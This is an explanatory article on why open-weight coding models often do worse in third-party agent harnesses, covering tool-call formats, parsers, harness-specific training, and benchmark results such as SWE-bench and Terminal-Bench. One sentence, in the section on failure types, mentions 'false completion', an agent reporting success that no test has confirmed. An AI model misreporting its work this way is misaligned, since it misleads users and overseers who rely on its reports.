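# Why Open-Weight Models Often Underperform in Third-Party Agent Harnesses

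## How a model, a harness and a tool call fit together

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program, called a harness, that lets it work on a computer. The model only produces text. The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools, runs the commands the model outputs, manages the session history and determines when to stop. Some papers call the harness a "scaffold". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness's work into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, the control loop, the actions available to the model, stored state, and verification.

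The same model can solve a task in one harness and fail it in another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 programming tasks. It solved 79.3% of them in the mini-SWE-agent harness and 70.1% in OpenCode. A model can also fail to call a tool at all. In *Model doesn't call tools*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, infinitebibliography described asking a model what test.txt was about. The model replied "Sure, I will read the file." and stopped without opening it. This happened in OpenCode or Open WebUI, a chat interface, though the user says the same weights call tools well in Claude Code. The model made more tool calls once a long conversation already contained some. This is one user's account, without logs, of a quantized copy of the model (one that stores its parameters at lower precision), so it is weak evidence on its own.

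An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Liu and Han, for example, ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own machines. People can use a closed model only through its maker or a licensed host.

A model's native harness is one that its maker built for it, used to train it, or used to obtain its published score. These may be different programs. Modular's *Agent harnesses* names Qwen Code, Kimi Code and ZCode as harnesses that model makers ship for their own models. A third-party harness is one built by someone other than the model's maker. The label depends on the model, so Claude Code is native for Anthropic's Claude models and third-party for all others.

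### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a diagram to a project's README file. The agent has to read the file first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows this case message by message through Codex, OpenAI's harness.

Codex first assembles a request containing instructions, the user's message and a list of tool schemas. Each schema gives the model a tool's name, purpose and arguments. For example, the schema for Codex's `shell` tool describes it as running a shell command and returning the output, and lists arguments including `command`, `workdir` and `timeout_ms`, of which only `command` is required. Codex also adds notes on which folders the agent may write to and what the current directory is. It resends the system prompt and tool schemas, together called the preamble, with every call to the model. Liu and Han measured the preamble at about 800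 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a model only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template is the rule for turning a request, including its list of messages, into one such sequence. Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows that tool schemas go through the same template as the messages. The template adds special tokens that mark boundaries, such as where the list of tools ends and where the user's turn begins. When Codex runs with OpenAI's models, OpenAI's servers do this step. The server puts the system message, tools and instructions first, in an order it determines, followed by the conversation. Bolin remarks that another implementation of the same interface could use a different order.

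Next the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool for the harness to run and gives its arguments. In the README case, the call names `shell` and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Ronacher (2026) stresses in *Better Models* that a tool call is only text. The model was trained on many calls in one particular format, and it writes new calls in that format. The formats differ between model families. In Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, a guide to an open-weight model, a request for the weather in London is written as `call:get_current_temperature{location:London}`, once the special tokens around it are removed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a quite different layout.

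The parser then finds the call in the model's raw output and converts it into a form the harness can run. The parser and chat template are both part of the serving software, which runs the model and exposes it through an API. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the server has to get both right. *Tool Calling*, a guide for the common serving program vLLM, gives a command for starting a Llama 3.1 model that names a template file and a parser, `llama3_json`. Red Hat, which distributes a version of vLLM, explains that the parser setting determines how the server extracts tool calls from the model's output. Modular also lists stop tokens, the maximum context length and a separate parser for the model's reasoning among the settings that must suit the model. A harness and a server can therefore use the same API and still work badly together if these settings are wrong.

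The harness now checks the arguments against the schema and runs the command. If the check fails, the model usually gets an error message and another try. In a stricter method, constrained decoding, the serving software blocks any token that would break the schema while the model is still writing. Without it, in Ronacher's words, the model is "merely following a learned convention". How strictly a harness checks matters even in simple cases. The schema in Bolin's post declares `command` to be an array, but the sample call passes a plain string. A strict validator would reject that call, though the post is presumably simplifying.

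Finally, Codex adds the call and its output to the history, linked by a shared identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The previous prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse earlier computation. The loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call. The full record of one attempt, including its messages, calls and results, is called a trajectory. Long trajectories can exceed the model's context window, which is the number of tokens it can handle at once. Many harnesses then shorten or summarise the history to make it fit, a process called compaction.

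This stopping rule explains why the session in the Hugging Face complaint ended abruptly. The harness treats any reply without a tool call as a final answer, so the session ends if the model says it will read a file but doesn't make the call.

### Five harnesses

The harnesses that recur in the research differ a good deal in what they give the model.

mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the SWE-bench benchmark, is the smallest. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python, and the model gets one tool, the bash command line. According to mini-SWE-agent's own description, it does not even need a model's tool-calling interface, so it can run with "literally any model". Each command runs as a separate process, and a change of directory in one command has no effect on the next. The history only ever grows. In the version Liu and Han used, the harness trims very long command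 outputs but never compacts, and an attempt ends when the history overflows the context window.

Codex gives the model a shell, web search and a tool for updating a plan, along with any tools the user adds through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. It is open-source, compacts context automatically and comes with separate instruction files for particular OpenAI models.

OpenHands, another open-source harness, gives the model a terminal, a file editor, a task tracker and a browser by default (*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, 2026). Only older versions let the model run Python in a notebook cell. The OpenHands terminal stays open between commands, unlike mini-SWE-agent's, so the model can send keystrokes to a program that is already running. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a sandboxed workspace and an event log of commands, edits and results, which serves as the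 agent's memory.

OpenCode, also open-source, splits the work among many narrower tools. Its *Tools* documentation lists `read` for files, `glob` and `grep` for searching, `edit` and `write` for changes, `shell` for commands, and others for using the web, running sub-agents and asking the user questions. The set depends on the model. Supported GPT models get `patch`, which can change several files at once, while all other models get `edit` and `write` instead. Tool names also change between releases. Liu and Han list `bash` and `task` for version 1.18, while the documentation lists `shell` and `subagent`. A claim that a model "works in OpenCode" therefore applies to one release and one set of tools.

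Claude Code, Anthropic's closed-source harness, has the longest list of tools, with more than forty described in its *Tools reference*. Some are basic, such as `Read`, `Edit` and `Bash`, while others schedule later work or publish web pages. Many appear only under certain settings, and a typical session mostly involves reading, editing and running commands. Both Claude Code and OpenCode compact the history automatically. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Code reached other vendors' models through a compatibility layer, which added another piece of software between the model and the harness.

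### What the failures look like

The failures fall into seven visible kinds, and the table gives a one-line example of each. Examples are invented, and marked as such, where no real log line was available.

| Failure | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an action without calling a tool | `Sure, I will read the file.` | user report |
| Calling an undefined tool | `Model tried to call unavailable tool 'Write'` | OpenCode error |
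| Malformed call | `Failed to call a function. Please adjust your prompt.` | API error |
| Wrong arguments | `{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}` | rejected edit |
| Repeating a call without progress | `shell {"command": "cat README.md"}` (fifth time, same output) | invented |
| Stopping early | `"finish_reason": "length"` | invented |
| Ignoring an instruction | `shell {"command": "cd packages/core && bun test"}` | invented |

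*Tool Calling Issues with Open Source Models in OpenCode*, a bug report by rileyhilliard, describes calls to an undefined tool. Two small Qwen2.5-coder models, now old, called `Write`, but OpenCode's tool is named `write`, so the harness rejected the calls. `Write` would have been the correct name in Claude Code. A third model in the report, granite3.3, produced only text and no tool calls.

The malformed call is harder to diagnose. In *Why do Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 fail at simple file editing?*, a thread on the hosting company Groq's forum, a user reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B failed with OpenCode's file-editing tools, while gpt-oss-120b used them successfully. The error message refers to a separate field containing the model's output. Without that output, nobody can tell whether the model wrote broken syntax or a valid call in a form the server did not recognise.

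A call can also be well formed but carry the wrong arguments. In Ronacher's example, an edit contained the correct old and new text but also an invented key, `requireUnique`, and the harness, Pi, rejected it. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest closed models of its time, so this kind of failure is not limited to open-weight models.

An agent can have good reason to repeat a tool call, such as reading a file again after editing it. Repetition is a failure when nothing has changed between the calls. Modular lists such loops among the predictable failures of a model without a well-designed harness. It also lists false completion, a form of stopping early in which the agent reports success when no test has confirmed it.

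Another is a reply that reaches its length limit, shown in the table as `"finish_reason": "length"`. Liu and Han found that 34 of OpenCode's attempts with Qwen3.8-27B ended on a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code also received cut-off replies from the model in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and the cut-off was usually harmless. "The model stopped early" is therefore a doubtful description of what went wrong in OpenCode.

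Ignored instructions are the easiest failures to miss because they often cause no error. OpenCode's documentation says to set `workdir` instead of putting `cd` in a command. The command in the table uses `cd` anyway and runs without an error, so someone reading the log has to know the rule to notice that it was broken.

These failures are named for what appears in the log, so their names don't identify the cause. If a call is missing, the model may never have written one, or it may have written one that the parser missed.

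### The two benchmarks

Much of the evidence consists of pass rates (the share of tasks solved) on two benchmarks. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people selected from the larger SWE-bench. The agent has to change the project's code to resolve each issue, and the benchmark's tests check the result.

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) evaluates agents on command-line tasks. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. The maintainers now revise the benchmark continually, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 3.0 launched with 74 harder tasks, and version 4.0 dropped eight tasks and changed the time and memory limits.

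A score on either benchmark measures a model and a harness together. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude 5 Fable scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness, each with a margin of about two points. In the first results for version 3.0, the only open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored 5.1%, while the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, but GLM 5.2 ran only in Claude Code, a third-party harness for that model, so the results cannot show how much of the gap is due to the model. A separate SWE-bench leaderboard avoids this problem by running every model in mini-SWE-agent.

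A score can also depend on the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark or to a model's API. It can also vary by chance, so the pass rate shifts even in a rerun, where the same model repeats the same tasks in the same harness with nothing changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code solved 82.7% of Liu and Han's larger task set the first time and 84.0% the second.

### The rival explanations

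There are several competing explanations, and more than one may apply to the same failure. Training inside one harness may give a model habits that suit only that harness. Unfamiliar tools and message formats may cause a capable model to format its tool calls incorrectly. The serving software may damage or lose a correct call between the model and the harness. Some harnesses may overload some models with long instructions, many tools and long histories. The opposing view is that changing the harness mostly affects the cost of a task, and that most reported gaps in pass rate are little larger than the variation between runs.

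## The case that training ties a model to one harness

Coding models learn agent work from trajectories, and every trajectory comes from some harness. A trajectory of a bug fix in OpenHands shows how to find and repair the bug, but also what OpenHands calls its tools, how it formats their results and when a session ends. People who blame training for the failures argue that a model learns both the debugging skills and the harness's conventions, and that the conventions become useless or harmful when the model runs in a different harness.

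*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026) says that a model trained in a single fixed harness often learns "how to solve the task under that particular harness's interface conventions" rather than simply how to solve the task.

### How a harness gets into the weights

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce recorded trajectories, usually ones that a stronger model produced. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, an open framework for training agents, use the standard objective, which in simplified form is:

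L = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the reasoning and tool call the recorded agent wrote at step t, and hₜ is everything that came before, including the instructions and all earlier tool results. π is the probability the model being trained assigns to aₜ given hₜ. Training lowers L by making the recorded actions more probable.

The objective's sum includes both the tokens that pick the right file and the tokens that spell the tool's name, without distinguishing between them. The harness's own output is left out of the sum but makes up much of hₜ, so the model is trained only on histories in that harness's format.

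In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of copying recorded tool calls, and it receives a reward, typically when the tests pass. These attempts still run inside a harness, and a habit that works only in that harness earns the same reward as one that would work anywhere.

The KwaiKAT team distinguishes three forms of overfitting to a harness. In format overfitting, the model becomes fixed on one way of writing actions, so the parser rejects more of its calls when the protocol changes, for example from structured function calls to commands inside a text block. In context-structure overfitting, the model depends on the order in which its training harness assembled the history, and it behaves worse when another harness arranges or shortens that history differently. In control-flow overfitting, the model relies on the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop, and it fails to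 plan for itself without those prompts. The team trains such models and responds to this diagnosis by training in several harnesses.

Open-weight models could be especially likely to become tied to one harness, because much of the public training data was recorded in OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, list four open collections of trajectories all recorded there (SWE-Gym, Nebius, SWE-Lego and CoderForge). Anyone who fine-tunes a model on this data also trains it to follow OpenHands conventions.

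### Four fine-tuned models in four harnesses

Thangarajah and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view. They compared four open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters, and the two models these were fine-tuned from, on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B and Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B were trained on OpenHands trajectories, SERA-32B was trained with a different pipeline, and Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in many formats.

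The table gives pass rates in percent. The figure in brackets is the difference in percentage points between a fine-tuned model and its base model in the same harness. A dagger marks a published score that the team did not rerun.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6† (+23.6) | 37.6 (+29.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) |
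| SERA-32B | 54.2† (+25.2) | 26.4 (+18.4) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5† (+21.5) | 15.6 (+7.6) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (base) | 25.2† | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7† (+24.5) | 20.4 (+6.4) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) |

Some models' scores drop sharply when the harness changes. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B drops from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B solves only 8.4% of the tasks in OpenCode, because OpenCode's parser cannot read the model's tool-call format. Most of its trajectories there contain no usable action.

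SERA-32B and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code. Their makers had trained them with a context of 32,768 tokens, which conflicts with Claude Code's fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens, so requests that worked in OpenHands returned errors. The team then extended the models' context with a scaling technique. The table shows the scores after this change.

The SWE-Lego result in OpenCode is consistent with format overfitting. The base model scored 18.4% in the same harness, so fine-tuning lowered the score there. However, the result is very weak evidence about whether the model can fix bugs in OpenCode, because a parser that handled its format might recover most of the loss. The team also used OpenCode 0.0.55, a much earlier release than the 1.18 that Liu and Han tested.

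Thangarajah and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the table. They argue that because the base models score about the same in all four harnesses, fine-tuning must create the spread. The gaps support this argument when measured in points. The best and worst harnesses differ by 21.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 27.8 to 44.2 points for the fine-tuned models.

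But a model that starts with a lower score has fewer points to lose. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B lost 29.3 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, more than Qwen3-32B's entire score in OpenHands. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, losing 72% of its successes, compared with 59% for the Nebius model, 51% for SERA-32B and 69% for Nex-N1 between their best and worst harnesses. Only SWE-Lego, with its unreadable calls, lost a larger share. It is hard to call 29.0% and 8.0% comparable, and the later fine-tuning cannot have caused a gap that the base model already had.

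The OpenHands column is also hard to compare with the other three, because all four of its fine-tuned scores come from other people's publications, while the other columns come from the team's own runs with a limit of 100 turns. Part of each drop from OpenHands may therefore reflect a different set-up. Without that column, SERA-32B varies by only 9.4 points across the remaining harnesses, less than either base model, but the other three fine-tuned models still vary more than their base models. SERA-32B is also awkward for this argument because it scores highest under OpenHands, although its makers trained it in a different harness.

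The figures in brackets are more informative than the spreads. In the three harnesses other than OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat their bases in 11 of 12 comparisons, the exception being SWE-Lego in OpenCode. So most of these models improved in other harnesses too, but unevenly. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, which fits the idea that much of what it learned is specific to OpenHands. SWE-Lego was also trained on OpenHands trajectories, but it gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6).

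### One model trained in Claude Code

A later experiment in the same study avoids most of these problems. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 576 successful trajectories that a larger open-weight model, GLM-4.7, had produced in Claude Code. They then ran the model themselves in three harnesses, before and after training, with the same turn limit throughout.

Training raised the pass rate by 10.0 points in Claude Code, the harness that supplied the data (from 42.8% to 52.8%). It raised the rate by 3.8 points in mini-SWE-agent (from 35.4% to 39.2%) and 1.6 points in OpenCode (from 46.0% to 47.6%). The OpenCode gain is only eight tasks, little more than the difference between Liu and Han's two identical runs.

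Thangarajah and colleagues present this as evidence that the skill transfers, and they report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent. Those figures compare the trained model working from its own written plan with the untrained model working without one. When both models write a plan first, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 in Claude Code, the training harness. The training helped in all three harnesses, but it helped most in the one where it took place. This is good evidence for a moderate version of the view, in which the gains from training in one harness carry over only partly to others.

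A newer release of Claude Code did not reduce the benefit. The trained model scored 54.6% in version 2.1.73 and 52.8% in version 2.0.76, which the team had used to collect the trajectories. The newer version has different tool schemas and manages turns differently, so the benefit did not depend on every detail of the old one.

How strongly training ties a model to one harness may also depend on which harness it was trained in. Thangarajah and colleagues cite a finding from the Qwen3-Coder-Next team that models trained in OpenHands did poorly in SWE-agent, while models trained in SWE-agent did moderately well in OpenHands.

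### Whether planning is the missing habit

If training teaches a model one harness's habits, the planning habits may be the ones that hurt it in other harnesses, as Thangarajah and colleagues propose. They distinguish explicit planning, a written plan that the model produces before it changes anything, from implicit planning, the way of working that a harness encourages turn by turn. Implicit planning covers how finely to divide the work, when to stop exploring, what order to call tools in and what to do after a failure. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning through its ordinary loop, and mini-SWE-agent has no planning structure.

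The team argue by elimination. All four harnesses run the same basic loop of tool calls and results, so they reason that a model that can work in one is able to work in the others and must only lack familiarity with their planning conventions. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the harnesses also differ in their tool schemas, message formats and handling of long histories, and the 8.4% in OpenCode shows that a format alone can ruin a score. The team acknowledge that planning varies together with these other features and that their design does not fully isolate it.

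The main planning experiment keeps the repair model and the harness fixed and changes only which model writes the plan. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct did all the repairs in Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of the tasks with no plan, 48.2% with a plan it wrote itself, and 49.2% with a plan from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger open-weight model. With plans from Claude Opus 4.5, it solved between 54.2% and 56.0%, depending on a model-selection setting, and with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 57.8%.

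The team compare the large gain of 15 points from the plan alone with SWE-Lego's fall of 8.4 points between OpenHands and Claude Code, and argue that planning could account for much of such a fall. But a good plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the smaller model part of the solution as well as planning conventions. The planning model could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the repair began, so it could find the faulty file and work out the cause of the bug. Such help from a stronger model would probably raise the score in any harness, including the one a model trained in, but the experiment used only Claude Code, so it did not test this.

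In a smaller but more direct test, the team asked two of the models from their table to write a plan before starting. The Nebius model gained 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode, and Nex-N1 gained 2.0 and 1.8. The two models score 13.9 and 24.3 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, so a self-written plan recovers only a small part of the difference. This doesn't test implicit planning, which an extra prompt cannot supply.

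For implicit planning, the team trained a second version of the Claude Code model on only the planning turns of the 576 trajectories, without the repairs. It solved 53.8% of the tasks in Claude Code without writing a plan, 11.0 percentage points more than before training, and asking it for a plan did not improve its score. They conclude that the model had learned Claude Code's implicit conventions.

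The model may simply have learned to search and read files with Claude Code's tools by imitating a stronger model. Planning in Claude Code involves a long search through the project, so the planning data came to 14,162 samples, or about 25 per task. The team say that their gains combine planning structure with general exposure to successful trajectories, and that they did not run the controls that would separate the two, such as training on deliberately poor plans. Planning may well be one of the habits that tie a model to a harness, but these experiments don't show that it is the main one.

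### When training lowers the score elsewhere

Training can also make a model worse than it was before, which is a more serious problem than an uneven gain. *CoTrace* (2026) contains an example. The project alternated between improving a harness and improving a model, Qwen3.5-9B. It first searched for better versions of the harness with the model's weights fixed, then trained the model on work done in the version it had adopted. One branch used supervised fine-tuning and another used reinforcement learning.

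On the project's own set of 102 terminal tasks, the supervised branch went from solving 78 to solving 88. Changes to the model accounted for six of the extra tasks and changes to the harness for four. The researchers then tested the models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues not used in the training. They ran each model once in mini-SWE-agent and once in the evolved harness its own branch had adopted. "No patch" counts the attempts that ended without a proposed code change.

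| Model | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | No patch | Solved in evolved harness | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 108 | 37.3% | 59 |
| After supervised training | 24.7% | 155 | 35.0% | 64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 84 | 41.0% | 36 |

Supervised training in the evolved harness lowered the model's mini-SWE-agent score by 10 points, and moving the same weights to the evolved harness recovered those 10 points. The untrained model gained only 2.6 points from its evolved harness. So the evolved harness helps both models, but it helps the one trained in it much more.

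Most of the loss comes from the model producing a patch less often after training. Among attempts that did produce a patch, it solved 54.2% before training and 51.0% after, which the researchers consider indistinguishable. Format overfitting doesn't explain the missing patches, because mini-SWE-agent ended about as many attempts over malformed replies after training (57) as before (55). The other attempts without a patch rose from 53 to 98, and most of these presumably hit a limit, such as the 250-step cap.

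That pattern looks more like control-flow overfitting. The project's harness, even before it evolved, reminded the model when it had used 70% and 90% of its steps, repaired malformed calls and prompted a final check before the model stopped. The most common additions the project kept were rules to break up loops of repeated commands. A model trained with this support has less need to learn when to give up on an approach or finish. This is a guess, because *CoTrace* does not test it directly.

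The model trained by reinforcement learning shows no such loss. In mini-SWE-agent, it solved six more tasks than the untrained model, which could easily be chance, and its malformed replies fell from 55 to 15. Its training prompt required a section headed "THOUGHT" followed by exactly one bash command, and mini-SWE-agent's prompt specifies almost the same format. The model had in effect practised a convention close to mini-SWE-agent's, so its cleaner formatting there is expected if training ties a model to one harness, and does not show that reinforcement learning avoids the problem.

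Other results from the project weaken the supervised case. The first supervised update raised the score by four tasks both in the original harness and in the next version adopted, so the gain carried over between closely related harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the supervised model solved an average of 18.3 of 89 tasks in the project's original harness, compared with 18.7 for the untrained model. That harness was at most slightly unfamiliar, so the lack of improvement must be partly due to the change of tasks. The project also ran each branch only once.

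### Changing only the tools

Moving a model between two real harnesses changes many things at once. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed the tool schemas and kept the tasks the same. Their agents did household chores in the text game ALFWorld, such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer, rather than coding tasks.

During reinforcement learning, the agents used 13 tools. To walk to a drawer, for example, an agent wrote `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. Kim and colleagues then tested the agents with two other sets of tools that had the same functions. The milder change renamed every tool and argument, so `Go` became `NavigateTo`. The stronger change also merged the 13 tools into five broader ones, so the same step became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. In both cases, the instructions described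 the new tools and gave the agents the information they needed to use them.

They also varied how much help the agent received. A sparse harness described each tool in one line. A middle version also listed the tools that would work at each step. A rich version added full descriptions of when to use each tool and a note of what the agent was carrying.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained in the sparse harness, handled the new names but not the merged tools. After training with GRPO, a common algorithm, it completed 2.7% of the chores with the merged tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any of this training. After training with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps, its success rate fell by 47.8 points when the tools changed, and 81.2% of its attempted calls were invalid.

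Where the new schema required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`, the model wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`. No `GoTo` tool existed in either the old schema or the new one, so the model was neither simply repeating a call it had learned in training nor following the description it was given. Calls to undefined tools look much the same in the logs of coding harnesses, and this experiment shows that training can produce such calls even when the parser and the task stay the same.

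Richer tool descriptions during training prevented much of the damage. The model trained with GiGPO in the rich harness fell from 86.9% to 69.6% when the tools were merged, and 95.7% of its calls were valid. Most of its remaining errors were valid calls made at the wrong moment. Training in the middle harness helped little, and that model fell by 45.2 points. One possible reason is that reading full descriptions helps an agent during training, while an agent given one-line descriptions can succeed by memorising the calls.

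Kim and colleagues also trained agents in the sparse harness and gave them the rich descriptions only for the test. These agents did much worse than agents trained in the rich harness from the start, with a gap of 22.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO. A better harness can therefore help less than expected if the model never learned to use what it provides.

These are small, fairly old models in a simple game, but the researchers found a similar fall on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, where success dropped from 54.7% to 33.5% after training with little guidance. The coding results also fit the distinction between mild and strong changes. Most of the benefit of training survived renamed tools, a newer release of Claude Code and a close relative of *CoTrace*'s harness. Larger changes caused damage, but not in every case.

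### Larger models

All the models whose performance fell in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer, but many open-weight models in use are far larger. Peng and colleagues found some evidence about larger models while collecting training data, when they had two of them, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, solve GitHub issues in both OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent.

Qwen3.5-397B, despite having nearly 400 billion parameters, occasionally called tools that OpenHands does not have. The study does not link these calls to a particular training harness. The team discarded the trajectories that contained them, and all the Qwen3.5-397B trajectories in its final data set come from mini-SWE-agent. With MiniMax-M2.5, which has 230 billion parameters, the team saw no meaningful difference in performance between the two harnesses on one of its main sources of tasks, so the model could evidently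 work in both, whatever harness it was trained in. The team chose mini-SWE-agent for those tasks because it was cheaper to run at scale.

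## The case that unfamiliar tools and message formats cause the failure

A capable model may fail in a new harness because the tools or message format are unfamiliar. This explanation overlaps with the one about training, since a tool is familiar only if it appeared in training, but it implies a different remedy. If the tools and format are the whole problem, switching to the ones used in training should restore the model's score without changing its weights, whereas a model that learned habits useful in only one harness needs more training.

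The best evidence comes from gpt-oss, two open-weight models of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, tried this repair on the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and matched OpenAI's published scores.

### The gap in the scores

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b solves 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. On the public SWE-bench leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent for every model, it solves 26%. For its own test, OpenAI gave the model a terminal tool similar to the one in Codex, but did not publish the harness.

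Part of this 36-point gap probably comes from unequal settings. OpenAI's 62.4% is for high reasoning effort, which makes the model think for longer. At medium effort, the default for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports 52.6%. SWE-bench (2025) left the GPT-5 models at their default medium effort when it tested them in mini-SWE-agent. If it did the same with gpt-oss, the gap at equal effort is about 27 points. OpenAI also used only 477 of the 500 tasks, but failing all 23 of the others would have lowered the model's score only from 62.4% to 59.5%.

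Two other evaluations support the leaderboard result. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, also ran gpt-oss-120b in mini-SWE-agent, and Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* covers three more harnesses.

| Harness | Run by | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own, high effort | OpenAI | 62.4% |
| OpenAI's own, medium effort | OpenAI | 52.6% |
| OpenAI's own, low effort | OpenAI | 47.9% |
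| Claude Code | Red Hat | 37.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI | 33.6% |
| OpenCode | Red Hat | 32.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench | 26% |
| Pi | Red Hat | 23.4% |

Every third-party result is at least 10 points below the score OpenAI obtained at low effort, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Crashes don't explain it either, because Red Hat reports execution errors in only 2.6% to 9.4% of its runs with this model. But the two mini-SWE-agent results differ by 7.6 points, so the leaderboard's 26% is an unreliable baseline.

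### The tools gpt-oss expects

Mavrin found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a tool that mini-SWE-agent does not have, in the leaderboard's logs for gpt-oss-120b. The tool takes one block of text describing changes to files, written in OpenAI's own notation. Mavrin says that gpt-oss calls `apply_patch` whenever it edits a file, even if the harness does not define the tool. After Mavrin added the tool from Codex, this failure disappeared. But 860 calls is fewer than two per task, and Mavrin does not say how many of the failed tasks contained one, so it is unclear how much of the gap these calls explain.

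A developer working on Codex had noticed the same dependence. In the description of a code change, *Add apply_patch tool*, the developer proposes replacing Codex's makeshift version of the tool with a regular one and calls this "critical for GPT-OSS models", but notes that the testing was anecdotal.

To find out which other tools the model would try to call, Mavrin prompted it with no tools defined and recorded its attempts. The prompts were 651 passages of reasoning taken from earlier agent logs. The model called `container.exec`, which runs a shell command, in 4.8% of cases. It called `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists a directory, in 3.4%, and `repo_browser.apply_patch` in 1.2%. Mavrin then wrote prompts for each tool to learn which arguments the model passes to it.

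Mavrin also asked the model to list its `repo_browser` tools. It named more than 170, most of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. A model's account of its own tools is unreliable, so Mavrin accepted a tool only if the model also called it when no tools were defined. In 1,201 such samples, the model called `print_tree` 101 times. It never called `delete_file`, which appeared in 8.8% of its lists, so Mavrin classed that tool as invented. The evidence for some tools is thin. Mavrin counted `open_file` as real based on three calls, and treated `read_file`, which the model called once, as another name for `open_file`.

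OpenAI's model card describes training with a browsing tool, a Python tool and developer-defined functions, but does not mention `repo_browser`. It does say that the terminal tool used for the coding tests included an `exec` tool, which fits the most frequent call in Mavrin's samples.

*ollama and oss-gpt-20b can't call tools*, a discussion about the coding assistant Continue, also contains a hint from an unrelated user. The user reports that the first tool call worked but that later ones went to non-existent tools whose names began with `repo_browser`. The user suspected that the later requests lacked the tool list, which would make this an accidental repeat of Mavrin's experiment. Changing the code that built those requests helped.

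### Where the tools are defined

Mavrin next defined the discovered tools and measured how often gpt-oss called each one on prompts suited to that tool. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Tool | Type of prompt | No tools defined | Tools defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | explore the project | 29.4% [20, 40] | 98.6% [96, 100] |
| `search` | search for something | 3.8% [0, 9] | 58.8% [48, 69] |
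| `open_file` | read some code | 1.2% [0, 4] | 21.2% [13, 30] |

These increases are large, but any competent model calls a tool more often once it is told the tool exists. The 29.4% for `print_tree` with no tools defined is better evidence of a habit from training. To measure how much familiar names help, Mavrin would have needed a third condition with the same tools under invented names and equally good descriptions.

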